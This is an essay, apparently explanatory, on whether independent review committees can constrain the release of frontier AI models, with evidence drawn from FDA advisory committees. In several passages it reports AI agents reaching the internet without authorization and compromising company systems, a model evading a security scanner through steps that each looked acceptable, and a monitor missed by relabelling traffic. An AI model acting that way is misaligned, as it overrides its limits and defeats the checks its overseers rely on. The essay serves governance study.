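# Whether independent review committees can constrain the deployment of powerful AI systems

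## What is an independent review committee, and when does it constrain a deployment?

An independent review committee judges whether a risky activity or release should go ahead, and it sits outside the product's chain of command. Universities and hospitals use such committees to vet experiments on human subjects, medicines agencies convene them to assess new drugs, and governments have used them to oversee nuclear reactors and research on dangerous pathogens. Technology companies began setting up their own in the 2010s, and some developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems now submit their models to one. It is still unclear how much this review matters when a company badly wants to release a model.

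Members of an independent review committee must be outside the chain of command, meaning that they don't report to the people whose budgets and careers depend on the launch, though this independence is a matter of degree. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) uses a broader term, the ethics board, for any "collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior". This definition covers a separate legal entity that binds a company by contract, a team of employees whom management can disband at will, and boards that only interpret ethical principles or listen to whistleblowers. A review committee in the narrower sense must judge particular activities or releases. An internal group can qualify if its members are separate from the product team, but it will have little independence from the company's leadership.

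### What a committee may be able to do

A committee's possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are to advise, to publish, to delay, to veto, and to appoint or dismiss the people who decide.

Advisory power is the right to give an opinion that the decision maker may set aside. For example, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has an internal Safety Advisory Group. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject the recommendations. If a committee also has the right to publish, leadership can still override it by proceeding against a stated objection, but customers, regulators and staff will know that it did.

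A committee with the power to delay can hold a release for a fixed period or until the company supplies missing evidence. When competitors release new models every few months, even a short delay can be expensive. But a decision maker who is sure of the eventual outcome can wait until the delay ends.

A veto is the formal right to prevent a release, but it isn't absolute. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company that defies a legally binding decision faces, at worst, liability under the contract. The contract may also let the company's directors override the committee, for instance if they vote by as large a majority as the committee did. In 2023 they knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, and it rules on content moderation at Facebook and Instagram, not on product releases.

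The right to appoint or dismiss decision makers ranks highest among a committee's powers because it influences decisions the committee never sees. Executives who owe their jobs to the committee have to consider its views all year. The strength of this power depends largely on the number of seats, since a committee that picks one director out of nine controls very little. The power is also too blunt to fix one flaw in one model, and members may be reluctant to fire a chief executive over a single launch.

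This ranking covers only formal powers, and a committee's influence may not match its rank. An advisory committee whose chair the chief executive listens to may change more launches than a committee that can veto a release but receives the documents only the evening before. A committee with a stronger power may also lack a weaker one, since a contract could grant a veto but forbid members to speak in public.

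### Four questions about independence

A committee's independence depends on who appoints its members, who can remove them, who pays them, and who controls what they see. Assessing each of these separately is more useful than treating independence as one quality, as people tend to do, because the same committee can be independent in some of these respects and not in others.

Meta set up a special formation committee to choose its Oversight Board's first members, and the board has its own committee to propose later ones. Schuett and colleagues argue that if the company kept choosing members, it could shift the board's direction over time. They recommend that removing a member require a special majority and a special reason, and that no member be dismissed over the substance of a decision. Renewal deserves the same scrutiny, because anyone who controls it could get rid of a troublesome member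 by quietly letting their term end. Meta's board members serve three-year terms, renewable twice.

Meta funds a trust several years in advance, and the trust funds the board, whose annual budget Schuett and colleagues put at $20 million. This protects members from a budget cut after an unwelcome ruling, though Meta must eventually decide whether to refill the trust. Many public regulators have less protection. In a survey summarized in Commbox's *Being an Independent Regulator*, 88 percent of regulators receive their budgets one year at a time, and the government's executive branch appoints most regulators' heads. Over half set no limits on the jobs that professional staff take before or after their service. Such movement between regulator and industry is one way capture happens, meaning that a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews.

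Information may be the hardest of the four for a committee at an AI company to get. An external committee depends on public sources and what the company provides, and the company can withhold material, supply it late or hide the important part in a long document. Employees on an internal committee see more by default and can ask colleagues questions, but management can dissolve their committee. So a structure that protects members from dismissal tends to give them less information.

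A committee that is independent on paper may not be independent in practice, and political scientists have tried to measure this gap in regulatory agencies. According to Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free?*, the case for independent agencies depends on a chain of causes: formal independence has to produce actual independence, which has to affect decisions, which have to improve outcomes. In *The independence of regulatory authorities*, Gilardi and Maggetti (2010) report a test of the first link. They scored formal independence from statutes, using items such as terms of office, dismissal procedures and the source of the budget. They assessed independence in practice using signs such as partisan nominations and how often people moved between politics and the agency.

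Across 16 European regulators, each extra point of formal independence was associated with 0.37 more points of actual independence from politicians, with a standard error of 0.43. Formal independence accounted for about 5 percent of the variation. Sweden's competition authority was more independent in practice than on paper, while its finance regulator was less so. These results don't show that statutes are useless, because the estimate is so imprecise that it is about as consistent with a strong relationship as with none. The scores also measure independence from politicians, whereas the main threat to an AI committee's independence is the company it reviews. Still, the result is a reason not to infer a committee's independence from its charter alone.

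### Frontier developers and the stages of deployment

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on catastrophic risks from such models, applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties and must publish, and comply with, what the law calls a frontier AI framework.

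A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, regardless of how the company plans to use it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time because, with the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A committee can hold the company to its framework, but it may overlook harms that the framework leaves out.

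Deployment means putting a model to use, and it usually happens in stages. The first is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use the model before or without a public release. The developer may then offer the model to selected customers, and later to everyone, through an app or through an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. At any of these stages, the developer can still restrict the model or withdraw it. The developer may also choose an open-weight release, publishing the model's trained parameters for anyone to download. No one can recall those copies, so a committee that mistakenly approves an open-weight release cannot reverse it. A committee that oversees a staged release has several decisions to make, each with more evidence than the last. In 2019, for example, OpenAI published smaller versions of GPT-2, an early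 language model, and held back larger ones while it watched for misuse.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment. But legal duties apply mainly at external release, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's AI Act covers internal use at all. California defines "deploy" as making a model available to third parties, which excludes the developer's own staff. It does require a large developer's framework to describe how the company reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to use a model extensively in-house.

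A committee that looks only at public launches may therefore review a model after it is already in use. Developers already use unreleased models to write code, generate training data and run experiments, and Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned or compromised model used this way could manipulate safety research or poison its successors' training data. They define internal deployment by the model's task, so a model counts if it does work that shapes the developer's research or infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. They reject the usual definition, which covers only models that nobody outside the company can use. The difference matters for a committee's remit, because a committee that reviews each model only once, before its first release, would have no occasion to look again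 if the company later gave that model control of a training run.

### What counts as constraint

A committee constrains a deployment when the release goes differently than it would have without the committee. The company might cancel or delay the release, add safeguards, or limit access, for example by serving a few vetted customers instead of publishing the weights. An opinion that leaves the release unchanged does not constrain it, however well argued. A constraint can also be a mistake, as when a committee delays the release of a harmless model for a year.

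This definition is hard to apply because it compares a real release with one that nobody observed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported in late September that OpenAI was holding back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar": the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorized behavior. The cause of the delay is hard to establish. OpenAI cited concerns from its own researchers, but the announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, at a time of public pressure over safety.

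OpenAI has also described pausing in-house use of a new model designed to work for long periods. The company paused and rebuilt its safeguards after incidents like one in which the model evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. Both episodes changed a deployment, but they are evidence of a committee's influence only if someone shows that a committee's judgment, or the expectation of it, led to the change.

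### Why a count of vetoes misleads

One simple measure of a committee's influence is the number of releases it has blocked. By this measure, the committees at two hypothetical companies, each with ten releases and no vetoes, would both score zero.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Releases that product teams planned | 10 | 14 |
| Plans that teams dropped before review | 0 | 4 |
| Committee objections | 4 | 0 |
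| Objections that management overrode | 4 | 0 |
| Releases | 10 | 10 |
| Vetoes | 0 | 0 |

Company A ignores its committee. At Company B, teams know what the committee will refuse, so they drop four weak plans before submitting them. The bottom two rows, which are likely all an outsider will see, are identical. Political scientists call what happens at Company B the law of anticipated reactions, in which people adjust to the power they expect someone to use, and the power then leaves no trace. A veto can even be a sign that a committee is weak, because it means a team thought a bad plan was worth submitting.

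Counting only outright prohibitions can understate how often a review committee constrains decisions, as figures from foreign investment review show. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, examines foreign investments in American businesses for risks to national security, and the president can prohibit a deal. In 2025, according to a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the committee reviewed 207 full notices, and presidential prohibitions ended two deals, less than 1 percent. The committee also imposed conditions in 25 cases, and in seven more the parties gave up because the committee saw no adequate remedy or because they refused its terms. If no case appears twice, that makes 34 deals, or about 16 percent. This figure still excludes deals that investors never proposed because they expected trouble.

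However, companies may drop plans for reasons unrelated to the committee. Another law firm, Reed Smith, reports that parties withdrew 61 notices that year. They refiled 51 and abandoned ten, three of them for commercial reasons. Company B's four missing plans might likewise have been poor products that it would have dropped without a committee.

Written records distinguish the two companies. The most direct evidence of constraint is a first proposal, a dated comment from the committee, and a final version that differs on the point in question. This evidence can be misleading, because a team that expects to bargain may ask for more than it wants and then concede the rest. The team's plans from before it wrote the proposal help to check for this. Recorded overrides settle the case of Company A, provided that someone wrote down the objections as well as the decisions. Without that record, a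 committee that management ignores looks the same as one that never objects.

Later events also help show whether a committee constrains deployment. If a company overrides its committee and the released model causes the harm the committee predicted, the company's next decision shows whether it learned from the override. For Company B, the best test is a change in the committee. If the four plans are revived soon after a strict chair leaves, the committee was probably what stopped them. Otherwise, commercial reasons become the more likely explanation.

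Outsiders can rarely run these tests on a frontier developer. California requires large developers to publish, with each new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. This requirement does not cover internal objections, overrides or abandoned plans. Developers send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and these are exempt from California's public records law.

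## What makes a decision maker heed a committee?

A committee stops a dangerous release only if it gets the evidence, recognizes the danger and objects, and the decision maker then heeds the objection. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time to change the outcome.

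People easily confuse having evidence with understanding it. In May 2026, engineers at OpenAI saw that AI agents under evaluation were reaching the internet without authorization. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the engineers didn't understand the wider significance until an audit in July. Between May and July, the agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A committee that met in June with full access to the logs might also have missed the danger.

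### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company is about to release a dangerous model. Its committee has a 0.9 chance of getting the relevant evidence. If it does, it has a 0.7 chance of recognizing the danger. If it recognizes the danger, it has a 0.8 chance of objecting, since some members may doubt themselves or worry about their seats. If it objects, the company heeds it half the time. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance that the committee stops the release is their product:

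0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25

A perfect veto would raise the last number to 1, but the result only to about 0.50. About half of the dangerous releases would still go ahead because the committee never objected to them.

In this example, a veto is still the best single improvement. Perfect recognition would raise the share of dangerous releases stopped to 36 percent, and perfect access to evidence would raise it to only 28 percent. But a veto helps less if the company already heeds most objections. If it heeded nine in ten, the committee would stop about 45 percent of dangerous releases, and a veto would add only five percentage points.

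A veto also makes the committee's mistakes binding. If the same committee objects to 10 percent of harmless releases, a company that heeds half of its objections will hold back 5 percent of them, and a veto would raise that to 10 percent.

### When a developer overrides

A simple model of the last step treats the developer as a calculator of costs. Let K be the cost of complying with the committee, such as revenue lost to a delay. Let p be the chance that an override becomes known, and L the loss if it does, as customers leave, staff resign or regulators start asking questions. Let F be any legal penalty that is certain to follow an override. The developer complies when

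K < pL + F

Take K = 100, L = 300 and F = 0. If p is 0.2, the expected loss from an override is 60, which is less than K, so the developer overrides. If p is 0.5, the expected loss is 150, so it complies. The developer switches at p = 1/3, where the expected loss equals K. At p = 0.2, a certain penalty of 50 would also make it comply, because the expected loss would rise to 110.

In this model, publicity restrains the developer only up to a point. If a rival's launch raises K to 200, the developer overrides the committee even at p = 0.5. If K rises above 300, it does so even in full public view. K, the loss from holding back, is likely to be highest for an AI system that is ahead of its competitors, which may also be the system that most needs review.

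A committee can partly get around this by asking for less. A developer that would refuse to cancel a release at a cost of 100 might add a safeguard that costs 30, even when p is only 0.2. So a committee that can propose conditions should be heeded more often than one that can only say yes or no, though the conditions may not be enough to make the model safe.

K and L may also fall on different people. A chief executive who has promised investors a launch may suffer personally from a delay, while the whole company bears the loss from a scandal two years later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only three of 12 developers had a board-level committee overseeing risk, and that chief executives mostly kept substantial discretion over whether to proceed. Moving the override decision to the full board would bring it closer to those who answer for the whole company.

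A legal penalty also matters only if someone is willing to impose it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. If a developer has never seen its committee go beyond a warning, it may reasonably treat F as zero.

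The most important thing missing from this model is sincere persuasion. A committee may show a developer that the developer's AI system is worse than it thought, and the developer may then delay the release. One could describe this as a fall in K, since a flawed product is worth less to launch, but the developer would be delaying because the committee was right, not because it feared the committee. The model also treats p as fixed, although a developer can lower it by telling fewer people about the objection. Habit is missing too, since managers may comply without calculating anything in a company where nobody has ever overridden the committee.

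Persuasion and pressure can interfere with each other. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005) presents a formal model in which a chief executive and a corporate board each hold information the other needs, and either may slant what it says to influence the outcome. In the model, the closer their interests, the more clearly they communicate. By this logic, a committee that a developer sees as an opponent will have more trouble changing the developer's mind, even when the committee is correct.

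### Five design choices

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. Most options help with one of the four steps but may hurt another.

**Responsibilities.** A committee that must review each release regularly has the chance to demand evidence and object. One that advises on research priorities or partnerships can speak up earlier, before the company has paid for a training run or announced a date, when it can still comply easily. Interpreting the company's principles helps members recognize problems, because it gives them a standard to measure a model against. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of Meta's Oversight Board, argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the company must not be able to change this standard for day-to-day convenience. Giving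 a committee the power to choose company directors, as Anthropic's trust does, mainly makes the company more likely to comply.

**Legal structure.** An external committee can object more easily than an internal one but has more trouble getting evidence. It can partly make up for this by sending members to project meetings, and it can build expertise by reviewing several companies. Whether a company complies also depends on the source of the committee's legal rights. If the rights come from a contract, F in the model above is the compensation the company owes for breaking it. Rights attached to a special class of shares are usually enforceable, so the company usually can't pay to ignore them.

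**Membership.** Technical expertise and time help members recognize a danger. Someone who spends an hour or two a week on a committee is unlikely to find a flaw that the company's own testers missed. Full-time members would know the company better, but few qualified people can work full-time. Senior members make compliance more likely, especially if the committee is advisory, because executives are more likely to listen to people they already respect. Financial interests can make members less willing to object, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in frontier companies.

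Voting rules affect whether a worried majority can object. If an objection needs three quarters of the votes, a minority can block it, and a high quorum has a similar effect when members are busy. A committee that can meet only when the company asks it to may be unable to respond to an emergency. Publishing decisions strengthens compliance because it raises p.

**Resources.** A committee with its own budget can hire specialists to rerun a test or explain a result, which helps it recognize problems. Protected funding, like that of Meta's Oversight Board, makes it easier for a committee to object. Schuett and colleagues advise committees to cross-check several sources of information, since reports from management may be too positive and those from whistleblowers too negative.

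### Appointments, raw results, time and silence

Rules on appointment and removal mainly affect whether members object. Adams and Ferreira cite earlier models in which managers' power to choose or remove directors produces passive boards, even if the managers rarely use it. Yoshino and Lemos recommend fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause. Staggering prevents a company from replacing a majority at once. The first appointments are the hardest to keep independent, because no committee exists yet to make them. A founding member of Meta's Oversight Board acknowledged in Just Security that Meta chose many of the original members.

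Access to raw results affects both evidence and recognition. A summary may state that a model passed a safety test, while the transcripts show that the test used only weak attacks. In March 2026 a member of the independent evaluator METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one monitor covered only traffic labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing a single setting relabeled an agent's traffic, and the monitor then missed it entirely. A committee that read only a description of the monitor would probably not have found this. The paper recommends that evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, and that a developer give reasons whenever it refuses a request.

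Reviewers first need a right of access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

Reviewers also tend to need more time than planned. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating the OpenAI agents on site but needed six. Governments have been moving toward shorter reviews. TNW reported that a proposed mandatory 90-day review of models in the United States became a voluntary 30-day window. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They acknowledge that neither number measures safety, since a short review can be better than a long one. It matters more to set a rule in advance about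 which checks must be complete before the next step.

The timing of a review also affects compliance. By the evening before a launch, the company has booked the announcement and promised the product to customers, so an objection is most expensive then. If the review period starts only when the file is complete, the company has a reason to deliver it early.

Finally, a charter has to specify what happens if the committee says nothing. A missing document, a canceled meeting or a tied vote leads to a release if silence means approval, and to a delay if it means refusal. Quarantine is an old example of delay by default. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that a ship waited outside the harbor when nobody could tell what it carried, because checking took longer than sailing.

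The difference could be large. In the worked example with a perfect veto, suppose the committee always knows when evidence is missing, and members who see a danger but are afraid to object at least withhold their approval. Dangerous releases then get through only when the committee has the evidence and misses the danger, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The committee would stop 73 percent of dangerous releases instead of 50 percent. This is an upper limit, because a company that hides a bad result can still submit a file that looks complete. The rule also lets the committee block a release by doing nothing, so it needs a deadline and a way for the company to appeal.

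### Inspections and complaints

A committee can look for problems itself or wait for someone to report them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives the standard account of this choice, in a study of how the US Congress supervises government agencies. It calls routine inspection "police patrol" oversight. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, this means that Congress reads documents, commissions studies, observes agencies in the field and holds hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups monitor the agencies, for example by giving them access to information and the right to challenge decisions in court.

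Relying on complaints takes the overseer little effort, because other people find the problems. Complaints may also deter misconduct, since an official who expects one may behave well to avoid it. McCubbins and Schwartz therefore argued that a legislature that holds few hearings has not necessarily given up on oversight. Self-interest may also explain why legislators prefer to rely on complaints. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes the argument that members of Congress gain few votes from routine monitoring, while responding to an alarm can make headlines.

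Oversight that relies on alarms works only as well as the people who raise them. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, describe a model by the economist Canice Prendergast in which clients complain when an agency denies them a benefit but not when it wrongly grants one. They compare this to students, who protest an unexpectedly low grade but not a high one. An AI review committee would face the same bias. Product teams and customers will complain about a slow or strict review, but few will complain that the committee approved a model too easily. An overseer who gets too many false alarms will also start to ignore them. Cameron and Gordon add that alarms are most useful when the overseer can check them with almost no effort. Claims about a model's hidden behavior are seldom that easy to check.

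Complaints have a further weakness as a check on release decisions, because members of the public can complain only about a model they have used. Their complaints may come soon enough to limit the harm from a staged release, but they come too late for an open-weight release. Before a release, employees and outside evaluators are best placed to complain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most of what outsiders know about developers' practices is what the developers chose or had to disclose, and argues for protecting whistleblowers. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) draws on cases from 15 industries and finds support for financial rewards, legal protection, anonymous reporting, adequate staff and advice for people who are still deciding whether to report.

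A committee therefore needs inspection to judge a model before its release, and complaints to learn whether the company was honest in the file it provided. Complaints also matter in the override model, because p rises if staff can safely report that management ignored an objection, even if nobody ever does.

### Would a veto lead companies to appoint compliant members?

An objection to strong committees is that companies will adapt to them. A company risks little by appointing critics to a committee that only advises. If the committee can block a product worth billions, the company has a strong reason to choose members who will never block one. It also has a reason to tell them less. In Adams and Ferreira's model, a chief executive who shares information gets better advice but also makes it easier for the board to interfere, so he tells a tough board less than a friendly one. They conclude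 that shareholders may be better off with a board that doesn't monitor too closely.

The worked example shows how much damage this could do. The changed numbers are again only illustrations.

| | Gets evidence | Recognizes danger | Objects | Company heeds | Release stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Veto, nothing else changes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.50 |
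| Veto, company shares less | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Veto, compliant members | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Veto, both problems | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.17 |

With compliant members the veto gains nothing, and if the company also shares less, the committee does worse than it did as an adviser.

The obvious remedy is to stop the company from appointing and paying its own reviewers, and there is good experimental evidence that this can change how reviewers behave. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants had to submit yearly pollution audits, and they normally hired and paid the auditors themselves. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have. Under this system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading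 as within the legal limit.

For half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to recheck a random sample of readings. In the second year they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors at these plants were 80 percent less likely to report false compliance, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some auditors worked in both groups at once, and they too reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from finding more honest people.

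Auditors in Gujarat already needed new certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their license for false reports. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting while the plants still chose and paid the auditors.

The experiment supports only limited conclusions about AI committees, partly because Duflo and colleagues changed several rules together and can't say how much each contributed. Their second team could measure the same smokestack again and compare the two readings, but whether a model is safe enough to release is partly a matter of judgment, and two honest committees may disagree. A second panel could still review a random sample of a committee's past decisions, which might at least expose members who approve everything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists proposals for AI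 that resemble the Gujarat reforms: pooled or public funding, and auditors whom a regulator assigns in rotation.

Another reply is that a company hurts itself by appointing compliant members, because outsiders will give their approval less weight. This works only if outsiders can tell which members are compliant, which is a reason to publish decisions under members' names. Who the members are also matters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024) suggests that former regulators and academics, who may care mostly about their reputations, tend to make a board tougher, while close social ties to the chief executive make it friendlier.

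The information problem has its own remedies. Adams and Ferreira find that the conflict between advising and monitoring disappears when separate boards do each job, as in some European countries, because the chief executive can then safely confide in the advisers. A developer could likewise keep an internal group for frank advice and give the veto to outsiders. Their model also assumes that the board depends on the chief executive for information, but a committee that can read the logs itself is much less dependent.

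These replies are fairly persuasive against the view that a veto is useless, but they show that a committee should have one only if it also has independent appointments and direct access. If a company insists on choosing the members, an advisory committee with the right to publish may be better. The replies don't solve the more basic problem that an AI company setting up its own committee has to volunteer for the new rules, whereas in Gujarat a state regulator could impose them. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such a strong external board.

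### A model charter for a release decision

The charter below combines these rules for a company willing to adopt them. Its numbers are placeholders. Directors can override most refusals, but only in public, which sets p to 1. The charter makes an exception for open-weight releases because no one can recall them. To make the clauses on decisions and overrides enforceable, the company should write them into its own corporate charter, although Schuett and colleagues knew of no company that had done this for an ethics board.

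1. **Scope.** The committee reviews each new frontier model before extensive internal use, before outside customers get access, and before any publication of its weights. It reviews the model again if the company removes a safeguard or gives the model much more autonomy.
2. **Members.** An outside panel appoints seven members to single six-year terms, with staggered starting dates. Members own no shares in a frontier developer and do not work for one until two years after they leave.
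3. **Removal.** Five members may remove a colleague for misconduct or incapacity, with written reasons. No one may remove a member because of a vote.
4. **Money.** The company pays five years of funding in advance into a trust and cannot take it back.
5. **Standard.** Before final testing starts, the company and the committee write down which results would rule out a release, much as medical trials use pre-set stopping rules.
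6. **Evidence.** The company hands over raw results, including transcripts, logs and failed tests. Members may question any employee and order their own tests. A named executive certifies that the file is complete.
7. **Time.** The committee has 20 working days from the day it receives the complete file. It may extend this once, by up to 20 days, if it gives reasons.
8. **Decision.** The committee approves, approves with conditions, or refuses, and gives its reasons in writing. Approval takes four votes. Silence at the deadline counts as refusal.
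9. **Override.** Two thirds of the company's directors may override a refusal. The company must publish the committee's objection, the directors' reasons and how each director voted at least ten days before the release. Directors may not override a refusal of an open-weight release.
10. **Complaints.** Employees, contractors and outside evaluators may report concerns to the committee in confidence, and the company may not punish them for it. The committee may reopen an approval if a report gives it reason to.
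11. **Record.** Each year the committee publishes how many releases it reviewed, how many plans changed after it objected, and how many refusals the directors overrode. A separate panel examines a random sample of its decisions, including approvals.

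## Do expert committees change decisions in medicine and research?

Medicine has used expert committees for decades and gives them very different powers. Advisory committees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote on whether the agency should approve a drug or medical device, but the agency can ignore the vote. Data monitoring committees watch a clinical trial's results as they come in and advise the trial's sponsor, often the drug's maker, on whether to stop the trial. Most research on people can't begin without approval from an institutional review board.

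### How often the FDA follows its advisers

*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) compared committee votes with later FDA decisions for 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from its committee's recommendation 22 percent of the time. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the agency was stricter than the committee in 62 cases and more lenient in 21.

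Those counts overstate how much more cautious the agency is than its advisers, because the committees cast far more favorable votes than unfavorable ones. MedCity News' *FDA often goes against advisory committee recommendations when votes are divided* (2019) reports that the FDA disagreed with 23 percent of favorable recommendations and 19 percent of unfavorable ones. Of 48 new products that the agency turned down against its committee's advice, 29 later won approval.

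Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, looked only at prescription drugs. They found 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021, and in 298 of them they could compare a vote with an FDA action. The two matched 88 percent of the time. For new drugs, the result depends on how long one waits:

| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
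|---|---|---|
| Positive vote, FDA approved | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Negative vote, FDA did not approve | 58 of 66 (88%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |

The second column leaves out votes that a later vote replaced. A third of the drugs that committees voted against eventually reached the market. Among approved drugs, the median wait for approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. New evidence may have justified many of the late approvals, but the FDA seldom asked the committee to look at it.

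In the earlier study, the FDA less often followed advice to restrict a product already on sale. It did not follow 13 of 27 votes on safety actions such as new warnings, mostly because it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA's actions matched 23 of 26 safety votes, though they studied only drugs and allowed the agency more time to act.

### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

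A year after the vote, the FDA and its committees agreed on 86 percent of new drugs. If the agency had approved the same number of drugs without regard to the votes, they would have agreed on about 55 percent. The votes and decisions are clearly related, but the votes didn't necessarily cause the decisions. The committee and the agency read the same trial data, and both would favor a drug with strong results even if the FDA ignored the vote.

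Daval and colleagues offer two more explanations. Advisers may correctly predict a decision that the FDA has already made, or the agency may organize the meeting to favor the result it wants. It can do this because it decides which drugs go to a committee, words the question, and invites temporary members for particular meetings. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* (Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that temporary members made up half of the voters at 88 meetings.

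Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because an agency that rejects its committee's advice may be ignoring it or may have information the committee lacks. In 2019 an FDA advisory committee voted 8 to 5 to delay a decision on selinexor, a blood cancer drug, until a larger trial had finished. The FDA approved it anyway, relying partly on confidential early data from that trial.

The most informative cases are those in which the FDA reversed its position after a committee disagreed with it. For example, the FDA rejected RP1, Replimune's melanoma treatment, in July 2025 and again in April 2026. Every patient in the trial had also received another cancer drug, so the agency couldn't tell which one had worked. On July 30, 2026, a committee backed RP1 by 10 votes to 3, and the FDA approved it a week later. Rao (2026) concludes in *The FDA AdComm Reboot* that the committee and the patients who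 testified appear to have swayed the agency.

But the FDA's commissioner and the head of the center that reviews such treatments had both left since the second rejection, and their successors may have wanted to approve the drug anyway. In September, the FDA then approved camizestrant, a breast cancer drug, after a committee had voted 6 to 3 against it (AJMC, 2026). This supports the suspicion, because leaders who simply favored approval would have made both decisions.

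### The aducanumab override

The best-known case of the FDA overriding an advisory committee concerns aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials after an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later that year, with more data, it announced that one of them had succeeded. In November 2020 the committee voted on whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

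In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug by a different route, its accelerated approval program, which accepts a substitute measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The agency used the removal of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. It had not asked the committee to vote on whether amyloid removal met that standard. Three committee members resigned within days. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, co-wrote the study by Daval and colleagues, which grew out of the controversy. Daval said such overrides happen about once a year, according to AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*.

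Biogen gained little from the approval. It first priced the drug at about $56,000 a year, then halved the price when few doctors prescribed it. In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024.

Medicare made its own assessment, so the committee doesn't deserve all the credit. Still, the committee's public vote had warned doctors and insurers that the evidence was weak. Ross had made a similar point about selinexor in 2019, suggesting that insurers might doubt evidence that had failed to convince a committee. The override model in the previous section assumes that whoever overrides a committee bears the loss. Here the FDA overrode the committee, but Biogen bore much of the financial loss.

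### When the agency stops asking

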